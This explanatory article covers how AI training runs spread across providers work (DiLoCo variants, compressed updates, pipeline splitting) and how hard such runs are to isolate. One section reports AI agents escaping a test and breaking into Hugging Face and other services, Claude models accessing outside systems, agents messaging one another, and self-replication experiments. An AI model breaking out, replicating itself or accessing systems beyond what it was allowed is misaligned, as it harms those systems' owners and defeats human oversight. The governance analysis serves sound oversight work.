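# Isolating an AI training run that is spread across many providers and countries

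## What changes when one training run has many hosts

A training run is the whole computation that produces or updates one AI model. For most of the history of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a big run took place in one data center, on chips that one company owned or rented. Anyone with the authority to stop it knew where it was. Since about 2023, researchers have published methods that let machines in different cities or on different continents train a single model while exchanging data only occasionally. The hosts of such a run can be several cloud companies that rent out chips, or many volunteers who lend theirs. This complicates isolation, which means cutting a workload off from the computing, network or storage it needs to continue. A host can shut down its own machines, but these may be only a tenth or a hundredth of the run.

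### Why training used to need one building

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the recipe for combining them. Training adjusts the weights. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the words that came next, and compute a gradient. The gradient has one number per weight, which gives the direction and strength of that weight's effect on the error. The program then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error and takes the next batch.

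One machine would be far too slow, so developers run many copies of the model side by side. Each copy, called a replica, holds all the weights and works through its own share of the data. With $M$ replicas, the simplest version of the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_m$ for the gradient from replica $m$, and $\eta$ for the size of the nudge. Real runs use fancier update rules, but the sum over replicas is the part that matters here. No replica can begin step $t+1$ until it has the average, and the average depends on every other replica. Each gradient is also as long as the list of weights, so at every step something the size of the model has to travel out of each replica and back.

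How long chips sit idle while they exchange data depends on the connection between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes four seconds to process. If the exchange adds one second, as it might inside a data center, the chips lose a fifth of their time. If it takes a minute over the public internet, they do useful work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

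For a model of serious size the numbers get silly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes a model like DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, and supposes that each machine has a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update carries 32 bits per parameter and makes the trip twice, up and down:

$$\frac{2 \times 671\ \text{billion} \times 32\ \text{bits}}{60\ \text{Mbit/s}} \approx 8\ \text{days}$$

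DeepSeek v3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of about 63 million, or roughly 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, the run would take about 5,000 years by this naive method, which nobody would use. Data centers avoid this delay with much faster connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the standard connection in a modern data center at 400 gigabits per second or more. Over one such link, the same update takes under two minutes, and a data center has many links working in parallel.

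Developers had other reasons besides bandwidth to keep a training run at one site. The Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the data's route adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading. Light also travels through optical fiber at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Rahman adds that technicians can look after all the hardware in one place, and that chips that share memory are less disrupted when one of them breaks.

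Breakdowns matter because one dead chip can stall a run that synchronizes at every step. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a run on 150,000 chips, each of which fails about once a year, so there is a failure every three and a half minutes. If the system cannot carry on with fewer chips, it does useful work only 72% of the time. Operators therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a complete record of the model's state from which training can restart after a crash.

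The fragility of training runs used to make them easier to stop, since disconnecting any part of a run halted the rest, at least until the operator reconfigured the job. Checkpoints make a run harder to stop, because a recent checkpoint survives the loss of every machine that produced it, and anyone who has it and can find new chips can resume training from that point.

### One operator with many sites, or many contributors

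Two groups had reasons to spread training across several sites. The largest AI companies were running short of electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the biggest runs of 2025 drew well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to a single site. Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research wanted to build models on pooled hardware instead of in a giant data center. Both rely on low-communication training, in which copies of the model train separately for many steps and then exchange small, compressed updates.

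Two different arrangements use the same technique, and Kryś and colleagues propose a separate name for each. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in multiple data centers at distances it has not published. In decentralized training, a community of contributors supplies the machines. The example here is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect and its contributors trained over ordinary internet connections on chips spread across several continents.

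Hardly anyone in the literature sticks to this terminology. Epoch AI applies "decentralized" to a single company's linked data centers as well as to volunteers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, does so deliberately, arguing that all training on more than one chip is "distributed" in the engineer's sense. That complaint about the word is fair, but it matters a great deal to a government trying to stop a run whether it must deal with one company or several hundred strangers. The 2025 terms at least distinguish between those cases.

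Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as having no central coordinating entity, but they concede that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote. INTELLECT-1, for example, had a company behind it. Who supplies the machines is a more practical test of decentralization than whether anyone is in charge, because someone is usually in charge of at least part of the job.

Neither term specifies how many companies own the hardware, either. An operator who rents chips from four cloud companies is doing distributed training, and so is a company that links four of its own data centers. These cases are very different for someone trying to stop the run. The company with its own sites can halt everything from the inside. Each of the four cloud companies has an ordinary-looking customer with a moderate-sized cluster, and may not know that the customer also rents from the other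 three.

### Four things isolation could be for

A provider is a company that rents out the computing, storage or network service on which part of a run depends. For a provider, "shut it down" covers at least four aims, and an action that achieves one can fail to achieve the others.

The obvious aim is to stop the computation. When a provider terminates the customer's machines, the computation stops only on those machines. The customer can still access checkpoints in its storage account unless the provider locks that too.

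A provider can instead leave the chips on and block the network, which stops the exchange of updates. This also halts a run that synchronizes at every step, because the next step cannot start without the averaged updates. Low-communication training can continue despite the block. According to Epoch AI, the machines in the INTELLECT-1 run worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, so a block that began right after a synchronization would not affect the local work for more than half an hour. Even after that, the cut-off replica is still a complete model and can in principle keep training on its own share of the data.

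Securing the weights means preventing any further copy from leaving and usually also keeping one intact for investigators, so a provider that hurriedly wipes every disk may destroy the copy they need. This is much harder with many hosts, because every site with a replica holds the entire model unless the operator has split the model's layers among sites. The time a provider has to act also depends on its connection. At 16 bits per weight, a 671-billion-parameter model fills about 1.3 terabytes. Copying that out takes two days over the 60-megabit home connection but less than half a minute over a 400-gigabit link, so a data center may have no time to deliberate.

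Once a copy of the model has left the training run, the remaining aim is to stop anyone from using it, but using a model takes far less hardware than training one. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, if the weights are compressed to fit. But they add that serving a model to many users at once still requires many specialized chips, which most people cannot afford. A provider therefore has some leverage over copies that run at scale, but almost none over a copy on a personal computer.

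Research on AI systems that might copy themselves also distinguishes having the weights from running them. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, taking the weights, copying them onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. A provider can interfere at any of these stages, but blocking the theft of weights does not stop a copy that is already running elsewhere.

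### Who is on the other side

The most important aim depends on who runs the training. Of the four situations a provider might face, two already exist, one has no known example, and the last exists in part.

The easiest case is a company that cooperates. Training across several data centers is established practice at the largest developers; Kryś and colleagues list Google's Gemini 1.5 as well as GPT-4.5. The company knows every site, holds the checkpoints and can halt the job with its own software. An outside provider's ability to cut the company off is a backup in case those controls fail or someone in charge decides to stop cooperating.

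Open community projects also train models across many hosts. INTELLECT-1 finished in 2024, and Epoch AI describes several more. These runs are easy to find because the people who ran them announced them publicly. They are hard to isolate because their contributors answer to different laws, most contributors have done nothing wrong, and a project can be designed to replace any who leave. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central point of control might leave no obvious place to intervene.

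Policy people worry that an operator might conceal a run by splitting it among providers, so that no single provider has grounds for suspicion. The motive would be to avoid regulation such as the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Public reports up to December 2026 contain no known instance, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, since a successfully concealed run would not be in the news. Kryś and colleagues say they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Rahman models whether it could work and does not claim to have seen it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes it as something that further technical progress might permit.

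A better reason for doubt, at least about the largest models, is how few companies could supply the computing power. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers able to deliver what a leading model requires, even across multiple sites. They also argued that smaller sites would need fiber connections too large to build unnoticed. The fiber argument is now much weaker, as Rahman notes that low-communication methods could in theory manage with under 100 megabits per second. The ownership argument holds up better, because the new methods reduce the traffic between chips but not the number of chips that someone has to buy or rent.

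An AI system outside its operator's control was a thought experiment until 2026. In July of that year, roughly 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The incident involved more than one provider's systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), citing Reuters, reports compromised accounts on four services and an attack launched from a test environment at Modal, a company that rents out computing.

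Other developers then reviewed their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. These cases were milder in one respect. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models did not break out of the test environment, which had internet access by mistake and which the instructions described as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents in all, with no others as severe.

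In these accounts, the agents broke into systems and left messages for one another, but they did not assemble outside machines to train a model, which remains hypothetical. The closest experiment concerns copying. In October 2026 Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, at only 0.39 tokens per second. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four trials out of five. The researchers had left the devices without a password, so they treat the result as an upper bound. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They expect that one would be hard to stop, though slow, because it would have no central point to switch off (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules*, 2026).

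## How training works with little communication

In ordinary training, the chips exchange data after every step. When that is impractical, an operator can exchange data less often or send less each time. The projects that train over the internet today mostly do both, and newer methods also let the chips keep computing while the data travels.

The idea of infrequent exchange comes from work on training models on mobile phones. In 2017 Brendan McMahan and colleagues proposed that each phone train a copy of a model on its owner's private data and send only the resulting weights to be averaged with those from other phones. Researchers call the general scheme local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that copies averaged only occasionally can learn as much per gradient as copies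 averaged at every step. In a run of $T$ steps, the number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to about $\sqrt{T}$, so a run of 10,000 steps could need only roughly a hundredth as many exchanges.

The proof covers convex problems, in which the error has a single valley, so every downhill path leads to the bottom. That guarantee does not hold for language models. Two replicas that train apart for long enough might settle in different valleys, and the average of their weights could land on the ridge between them, where the error is higher. A 2021 study of image classifiers by Ortiz and colleagues concluded that local SGD had problems at scale, and most researchers cautiously kept to 20 steps or fewer between exchanges.

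### One DiLoCo round

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that language models tolerate much longer separations. Their method (the name stands for Distributed Low-Communication) repeats the same synchronization round until training ends:

1. Every replica $m$ copies the shared weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$ that the previous round produced.
2. Each replica trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data and arrives at its own weights $\theta_m^{(t)}$. These inner steps use AdamW, the most common update rule for language models.
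3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, which records the net change over the whole round:

$$\Delta_m^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_m^{(t)}$$

4. The $M$ replicas average their pseudo-gradients:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Delta_m^{(t)}$$

5. An outer step applies the average to the shared weights, and the next round starts from the result.

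The simplest outer step subtracts $\Delta^{(t)}$ from $\theta^{(t-1)}$. This lands exactly on the average of the replicas' weights, which is plain local SGD. DiLoCo worked better with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running sum $v$ of past pseudo-gradients and moves further in directions that persist from round to round:

$$v^{(t)} = \mu v^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu v^{(t)}\right)$$

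with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\mu = 0.9$. Suppose a single weight starts at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.96. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average to 0.07. Plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.93. In the first round, when there is no history yet, the Nesterov step is $0.7 \times (0.07 + 0.9 \times 0.07) \approx 0.093$, so the shared weight ends up at about 0.907.

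The main experiment used eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model with $H = 500$. These predicted text slightly better than eight replicas that averaged at every step and used the same amount of data and computing. The researchers had first trained the model for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, but starting DiLoCo from random weights made the result only marginally worse. Increasing the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 cut communication twentyfold and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by 2.9%. A replica could occasionally miss an exchange without much harm.

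A pseudo-gradient contains one number per weight, as a gradient does, so each exchange in DiLoCo is as large as one in ordinary training. DiLoCo reduces communication by using one exchange where ordinary training uses 500.

### Shrinking the update

Quantization makes the update smaller by using fewer bits for each number. INTELLECT-1, for example, sent 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers and sends only the largest. Both methods lose information. Error feedback recovers part of it by having each replica store whatever it did not send and add it to its next update.

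Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these techniques with DiLoCo's long separations to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each peer, one contributor's group of at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, held one replica. Their update rule, SparseLoCo, replaces the pseudo-gradient with a compressed version $\hat\Delta_m^{(t)}$:

$$\hat\Delta_m^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta e_m^{(t)} + \Delta_m^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

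$$e_m^{(t+1)} = \beta e_m^{(t)} + \Delta_m^{(t)} - \hat\Delta_m^{(t)}$$

Here $e_m^{(t)}$ is the store of unsent leftovers, and $\beta = 0.95$ gradually shrinks old leftovers. Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries in each block of weights and sets the others to zero, and $Q$ rounds what remains to 2 bits. The second line saves the difference between the replica's update before compression and what it sent in the store. The outer step then subtracts the average of the compressed updates from the shared weights. It has no momentum, and its step size was 1 for most of the run, so Covenant-72B in effect went back to plain averaging, but of compressed updates.

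Suppose an entry must reach 1 to be among the largest in its block, and the pseudo-gradient for some weight is 0.3 in every round. The stored total grows from 0.3 to 0.585, then 0.856, then 1.11, and the replica sends it in the fourth round. Because the stored total fades by 5% each round, it can never exceed 20 times the change per round. The replica therefore never sends an update for a weight whose steady change is below a twentieth of the cutoff. Lidin and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe error feedback as allowing heavy sparsification "without information loss".

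The payload of one round follows from the settings. SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each block. Every value needs 2 bits for its size and another 12 bits for its position, because 12 bits are what it takes to count to 4,096. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, so each peer uploads

$$72.7\ \text{billion} \times \frac{64}{4096} \times 14\ \text{bits} \approx 15.9\ \text{billion bits} \approx 2\ \text{GB}$$

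The same update at 32 bits per weight would fill 291 GB, about 146 times as much. Most of the 2 GB stores the positions of the values. In theory, about 7.4 bits per value would be enough to encode these positions, but the researchers found that getting close to this limit took too much extra work.

Each round of Covenant-72B's training consisted of 30 inner steps, which took 20 minutes of computing, followed by an exchange that took 70 seconds on average. Ordinary training would have exchanged a full gradient at each of those steps, requiring about 4,400 times as much upload per round. Each peer downloaded more than it uploaded because it fetched the updates of all the others. With 20 contributors, the maximum in this run, each peer downloaded about 38 GB per round.

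The evidence that such heavy compression barely reduces performance comes from smaller models. The SparseLoCo paper, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), reports that SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo on a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas and 50 steps between exchanges. The replicas sent 6.25% of their values, four times the share that Covenant-72B sent. At 250 steps between exchanges, the two methods performed about equally well.

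### Exchanging while the chips keep working

In plain DiLoCo, the network is idle for most of the round and then has to carry the whole model at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the exchange over the whole round by dividing the model's layers into fragments, each with its own schedule. With two fragments and $H = 100$, the first fragment is exchanged at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains separately for 100 steps between exchanges, but the network never carries the whole model at once. Dividing a 24-layer model into three-layer fragments cuts the peak load to an eighth.

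The replicas also stopped waiting for the reply. A replica sends its fragment and goes on training, and the new shared version arrives a few steps later. By then the local version has moved on, so the replica blends the two:

$$\theta_{m,p} \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_{m,p} + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde\theta_p$$

where $\theta_{m,p}$ is replica $m$'s current version of fragment $p$, $\tilde\theta_p$ is the version that has just come in, and $\lambda$ sets the mix. An even blend worked well. A delay of up to 10 steps raised the model's error by less than 0.2%, though the researchers recommend at most five, since longer delays saved hardly any more time.

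They also cut each number in the update to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so each number can only be plus or minus a power of two. The replicas add up the incoming numbers at full precision, and the researchers found no loss of quality from sending only 4 bits.

The largest of these comparisons used a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between two replicas, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes and reached the same final error. Waiting 100 steps between exchanges reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and sending shorter numbers reduced it by another factor of 4. The researchers estimate that over a 1-gigabit connection, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run 8.75 hours.

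The figures for bigger models come from a simulator. To keep the chips training a 100-billion-parameter model busy 95% of the time, ordinary training would need a link of about 300 gigabits per second, while Streaming DiLoCo would need 1 to 5. The required bandwidth can even fall as the model grows, because each step takes longer and leaves more time for the exchange. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the simulator ignores the connections inside each data center.

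Douillard and colleagues also tried setting most of the update to zero, including by the Top-$k$ rule, and got clearly worse models than with 4-bit numbers. This fits badly with SparseLoCo, which left out more than 98% of the update's values when training Covenant-72B. Error feedback is a likely explanation, since SparseLoCo stores the values it leaves out instead of discarding them. The number of replicas may also matter. Douillard and colleagues mostly used two in their streaming experiments, and they thought a related pruning method might do better with more.

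### Continuing without the slowest replica

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the replicas in step with one another, so a single broken replica can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gets rid of that dependence by putting a coordinating program, the syncer, between the replicas. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, without AI chips, and keeps the shared weights. It handles one fragment at a time:

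1. Each replica trains at its own pace. After every step, it sends the syncer a count of the steps and tokens it has worked through since its last update.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until at least $K$ replicas have reported. This minimum is called the quorum.
3. The syncer fetches the fragment from the replicas that have reported, averages their changes and takes the outer step. A missing replica has a weight of zero in the average.
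4. The syncer sends the new fragment to the replicas, which swap it in and carry on.

A replica that has processed $n_m$ tokens in $s_m$ steps gets the weight $n_m \times n_m / s_m$. This favors replicas that have processed more tokens and those that used larger batches, whose updates are less noisy.

Most of the experiments set $K$ to 1, so that the run could proceed with a single replica. In a test with eight replicas on two generations of Google chips, waiting for all eight kept the chips usefully busy only 84% of the time. Setting $K$ to 1 raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often used the work of only one replica. The syncer was then given a grace window, in which it waits a little longer for the other replicas after the first $K$ are ready, but never so long that a chip goes idle. This brought the score back to 37.0 and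 kept the chips fully busy.

The team had on the order of a thousand real chips and simulated the failures of a much larger cluster by generating failure logs. With 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, an ordinary run that can shrink to its healthy chips after each failure would do useful work 58% of the time. Eight decoupled replicas would do useful work 88% of the time, and at least one of them would be training at nearly every moment. The team also trained a 5-billion-parameter model while imitating these failures. The model averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for one trained in an ordinary run without failures.

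Chips in these simulations fail at random and later come back, so the tests do not cover what happens when a provider removes an entire site for good. But the same design lets an operator add replicas mid-run. When the team added twelve replicas to the initial four for part of a run, with the total amount of computing held fixed, training took 62% of the original time.

### Splitting the model among machines

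All the methods so far require every site to hold a complete replica of the model. That rules out contributors with a single gaming card, which has far too little memory for a large model. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine only a few consecutive layers. The first machine runs a batch through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. Once the batch reaches the end of the chain, gradients travel back through the machines in reverse order.

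This traffic flows with every batch, so long periods of separate work cannot reduce it. However, it takes up a smaller share of training time in larger models. Epoch AI explains that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of the activations but quadruples the computation.

A fixed chain of machines stops working when any one of them fails. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that instead forms temporary pipelines at random from the available machines and rebalances them after a failure. With compression, the researchers trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on cheap cloud chips that the cloud company could reclaim at any time, over connections slower than 200 megabits per second. The model reused its weights in several places, and without this sharing it would have had about 13 billion parameters.

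The startup Pluralis Research extended the approach to home computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven stages. Each stage has copies on several contributors' machines. Small routing programs, which need no AI chip, send each slice of a batch through one machine per stage. They give more work to faster machines and skip any that have failed.

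Without compression, the activations for one slice amount to hundreds of megabits at each boundary between stages, which a good home connection would take about a second to send. The Agora team reduced this traffic about a hundredfold by restricting the activations to a small subspace, where far fewer numbers can describe them. Machines with the same stage still have to keep its weights consistent. Each one takes its own training steps, and from time to time they average a small fraction of their weights in the background.

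A contributor to such a run never has the whole model, so someone who seizes or copies one contributor's machine gets only about a seventh of it. Avraham and colleagues make the stronger claim that no single party ever has the full weights. This is hard to reconcile with the services that Pluralis itself hosts, which save the run's checkpoints, so the claim is more likely to be true of the contributors than of the company.

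### Reinforcement learning with old weights

After training a model on existing text, developers today often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Epoch AI describes the common version, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and each attempt is scored relative to the others.

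This work divides easily among distant machines. A few of them, the trainers, calculate the updates. The others only generate attempts, by running the model and sending back the text. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generating machines keep producing text while new weights are on their way, often using a version that is 2 to 5 updates old.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in this way, starting from the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B and using more than 800 machines. The traffic is very uneven. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of the model is 64 GB, and each generating machine or group of machines regularly needs a new copy, while a 10,000-token attempt is a text file of about 40 KB.

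The generating machines used about four times as much computing power as the trainers, partly because Prime Intellect added a filter. It discards all attempts at a problem if they get the same score, because the model can learn nothing from them. The generating machines then have to produce more text for each update. They never exchange anything with one another, so the run can lose any of them without losing part of the model. But each has a recent copy of the weights, or part of one.

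### The price in computing

Training over slow connections wastes computing power in two ways: chips sit idle during the exchange, and the model learns less from each operation.

Idle time is the smaller problem. In the Covenant-72B run, the chips worked 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report about 82% for INTELLECT-1, which used an earlier form of DiLoCo on a model a seventh of the size. DiLoCo also needs more memory, because each replica stores five lists as long as the model instead of the usual three, which hold the weights and the optimizer's records. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of the increase by keeping the two extra lists in the computer's ordinary memory and loading only the fragment it needs onto the chip.

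The loss of learning is harder to pin down, because it depends on what DiLoCo competes against. The original experiments of Douillard and colleagues on a 150-million-parameter model included several alternatives:

| Training method | Time | Computing | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight replicas, averaging at every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight replicas, DiLoCo with 500 steps apart | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
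| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produces a better model than the other method that finishes in the same time. But one replica trained for eight times as long uses the same amount of computing and produces a better model still. The eight replicas in effect train on very large batches, and a model learns less from each example when batches are large. Adding more replicas soon brings little benefit. Going from 8 replicas to 64 took eight times as much computing and only improved the perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

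Epoch AI expresses the loss as lost computing power. Its figure comes from its reading of *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of DiLoCo at different scales by Zachary Charles and colleagues. Going from one replica to eight has the same effect on the model as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI then extends this to 10,000 replicas and gets a factor of 6. The calculation amounts to multiplying the cost by 1.5 each time the number of replicas grows eightfold:

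$$\text{cost factor} \approx 1.5^{\log_8 M} \approx M^{0.195}$$

For 20 replicas, as in Covenant-72B, this gives about 1.8, and for 64 it gives 2.25. Only the increase from one to eight replicas is based on measurement. Epoch AI calls its extrapolation to 10,000 replicas naive, and nobody has published a run with close to that many full replicas. Covenant-72B also used SparseLoCo and synchronized its replicas much more often than the first DiLoCo experiments, which did so every 500 steps, so its true factor could be quite different from 1.8.

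Other experiments suggest that the penalty shrinks as models get larger. In tests by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges was slightly worse than ordinary training for small models but caught up as the models grew to 4 billion parameters. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, training with eight replicas and ordinary training produced no clear difference in test scores for models of up to 9 billion parameters, though standard tests could miss a modest loss of efficiency. Covenant-72B is far larger, but no equivalent model was trained on the same data in a single data center, so it cannot establish whether the penalty shrinks with size.

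In pipeline methods, the compressed and delayed traffic mainly slows the machines down. Avraham and colleagues report that their volunteers' machines processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power would have, so processing the same number of tokens takes about 1.6 times the computing. The resulting model was also slightly worse than one from a centralized reference run.

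An operator can make up for a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 by renting proportionally more chips or training for longer. If the factor of 6 for 10,000 replicas is even roughly right, a very large pool of small contributors would need several times the computing power of a data center to match it.

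## How large such runs have been and could become

Projects that pool machines over the internet trained models of about 1 billion parameters in 2024 and one of 72 billion in 2026. Companies that own several data centers have trained much larger models across their sites but publish little about how they do it. The pooled runs are therefore the best evidence of what an operator can achieve without a giant data center.

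### The runs so far

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source version of DiLoCo, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on machines in three countries on two continents and kept the chips busy 90 to 95% of the time. In a short test, though, eight replicas learned less than an ordinary run did from the same amount of computing.

Five larger runs followed. Four of them trained a model from scratch, while INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning to improve an existing one.

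| Run | Published | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Contributors | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | Up to 14 machines at once, on several continents | Approved contributors |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | – | – | – | Over 800 machines | Anyone |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 3 × 10²³ | – | – | Approved contributors |
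| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 8 B200s per peer | Up to 20 peers at once, at least 70 in all | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 2.6 × 10²² | Mostly consumer graphics cards | 330 machines | Anyone |

Most of these figures come from Lidin and colleagues, who compared Covenant-72B with its predecessors, and from Avraham and colleagues for Pluralis-8B. The FLOP totals for Pluralis-8B and for Consilience 40B, a Nous Research model, are estimates. They use a common rule of thumb, by which training takes about six operations per parameter and token. For Pluralis-8B this gives

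$$6 \times 8.6\ \text{billion} \times 500\ \text{billion} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI gives a range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP for INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and an earlier Pluralis model. If the top of that range refers to Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B is not the pooled run that used the most compute, contrary to what Lidin and colleagues claim.

Pluralis-8B had less computing power than its number of contributors might suggest. Its machines together processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations their chips could theoretically perform. The pool's theoretical speed was therefore about 40,000 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates its H100, a standard data center chip, at about 990 trillion, so the network's theoretical speed equaled that of about 41 H100s, which would fill about five servers. Because the network was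 only 63% as efficient as a conventional cluster, about 26 H100s in one room would have trained the model just as fast.

Covenant-72B had fewer contributors but far more hardware. At its maximum of 20 peers, it ran on at least 160 B200s, equivalent to about 360 H100s. That is still far less than large companies use. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,384 H100s.

Although anyone could join Covenant-72B, joining was expensive. Eight H100s cost about $200,000 at the price Rahman assumes, and the peers used B200s, which are newer and faster, so they were unlikely to be hobbyists. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 peers from their IDs on a blockchain. The true number may be higher because an ID can pass from one peer to another.

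A rental company can switch its machines off, so it would help a provider to know how many of these machines were rented. The main text of the Covenant-72B report specifies the chips but not who owned them. Eight B200s need the power and cooling of a data center, so many of the peers were probably in commercial facilities, on servers they rented or owned. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues describe the typical contributor's card as individually owned, and Pluralis added a small set of machines itself. Neither description is precise enough to show what share of each run cloud companies could have shut down.

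### Two claims that need discounting

In June 2025, researchers at China Mobile and the startup Zero Gravity Labs (0G Labs) announced a pooled run of a bigger model than any in the table. Their paper, *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reports that they could pretrain a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. They combined DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism and call the result the first decentralized training framework successfully applied to a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

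The researchers simulated the slow network by using a standard Linux tool to limit the bandwidth between their machines, and they trained the model only partially, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). This is a fair test of whether the method copes with a slow connection, but not of whether it copes with long delays, unreliable lines or contributors who leave. The paper's most quoted number, a speedup of 357 times for DiLoCoX, is relative to an ordinary full exchange over the same slow link, a method nobody would choose for a model of this size.

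CrowdGPT, a volunteer project from 2026, is still only a proposal for a training run. The project released *Crowd-v1*, a model of about 657 million parameters, with random weights for volunteers to train, and the model can produce only gibberish until they do. Even a successful run would be smaller than OpenDiLoCo's.

### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B, before any chat training, on seven standard multiple-choice tests and compared it with older pooled models and models from conventional clusters. The table below adds the average over the seven tests and, for the conventional models, a FLOP estimate by the same rule of thumb as before. MMLU is an exam of four-choice questions from 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%.

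| Model | Where trained | FLOP | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 8 × 10²² | 41.7 | 61.3 |
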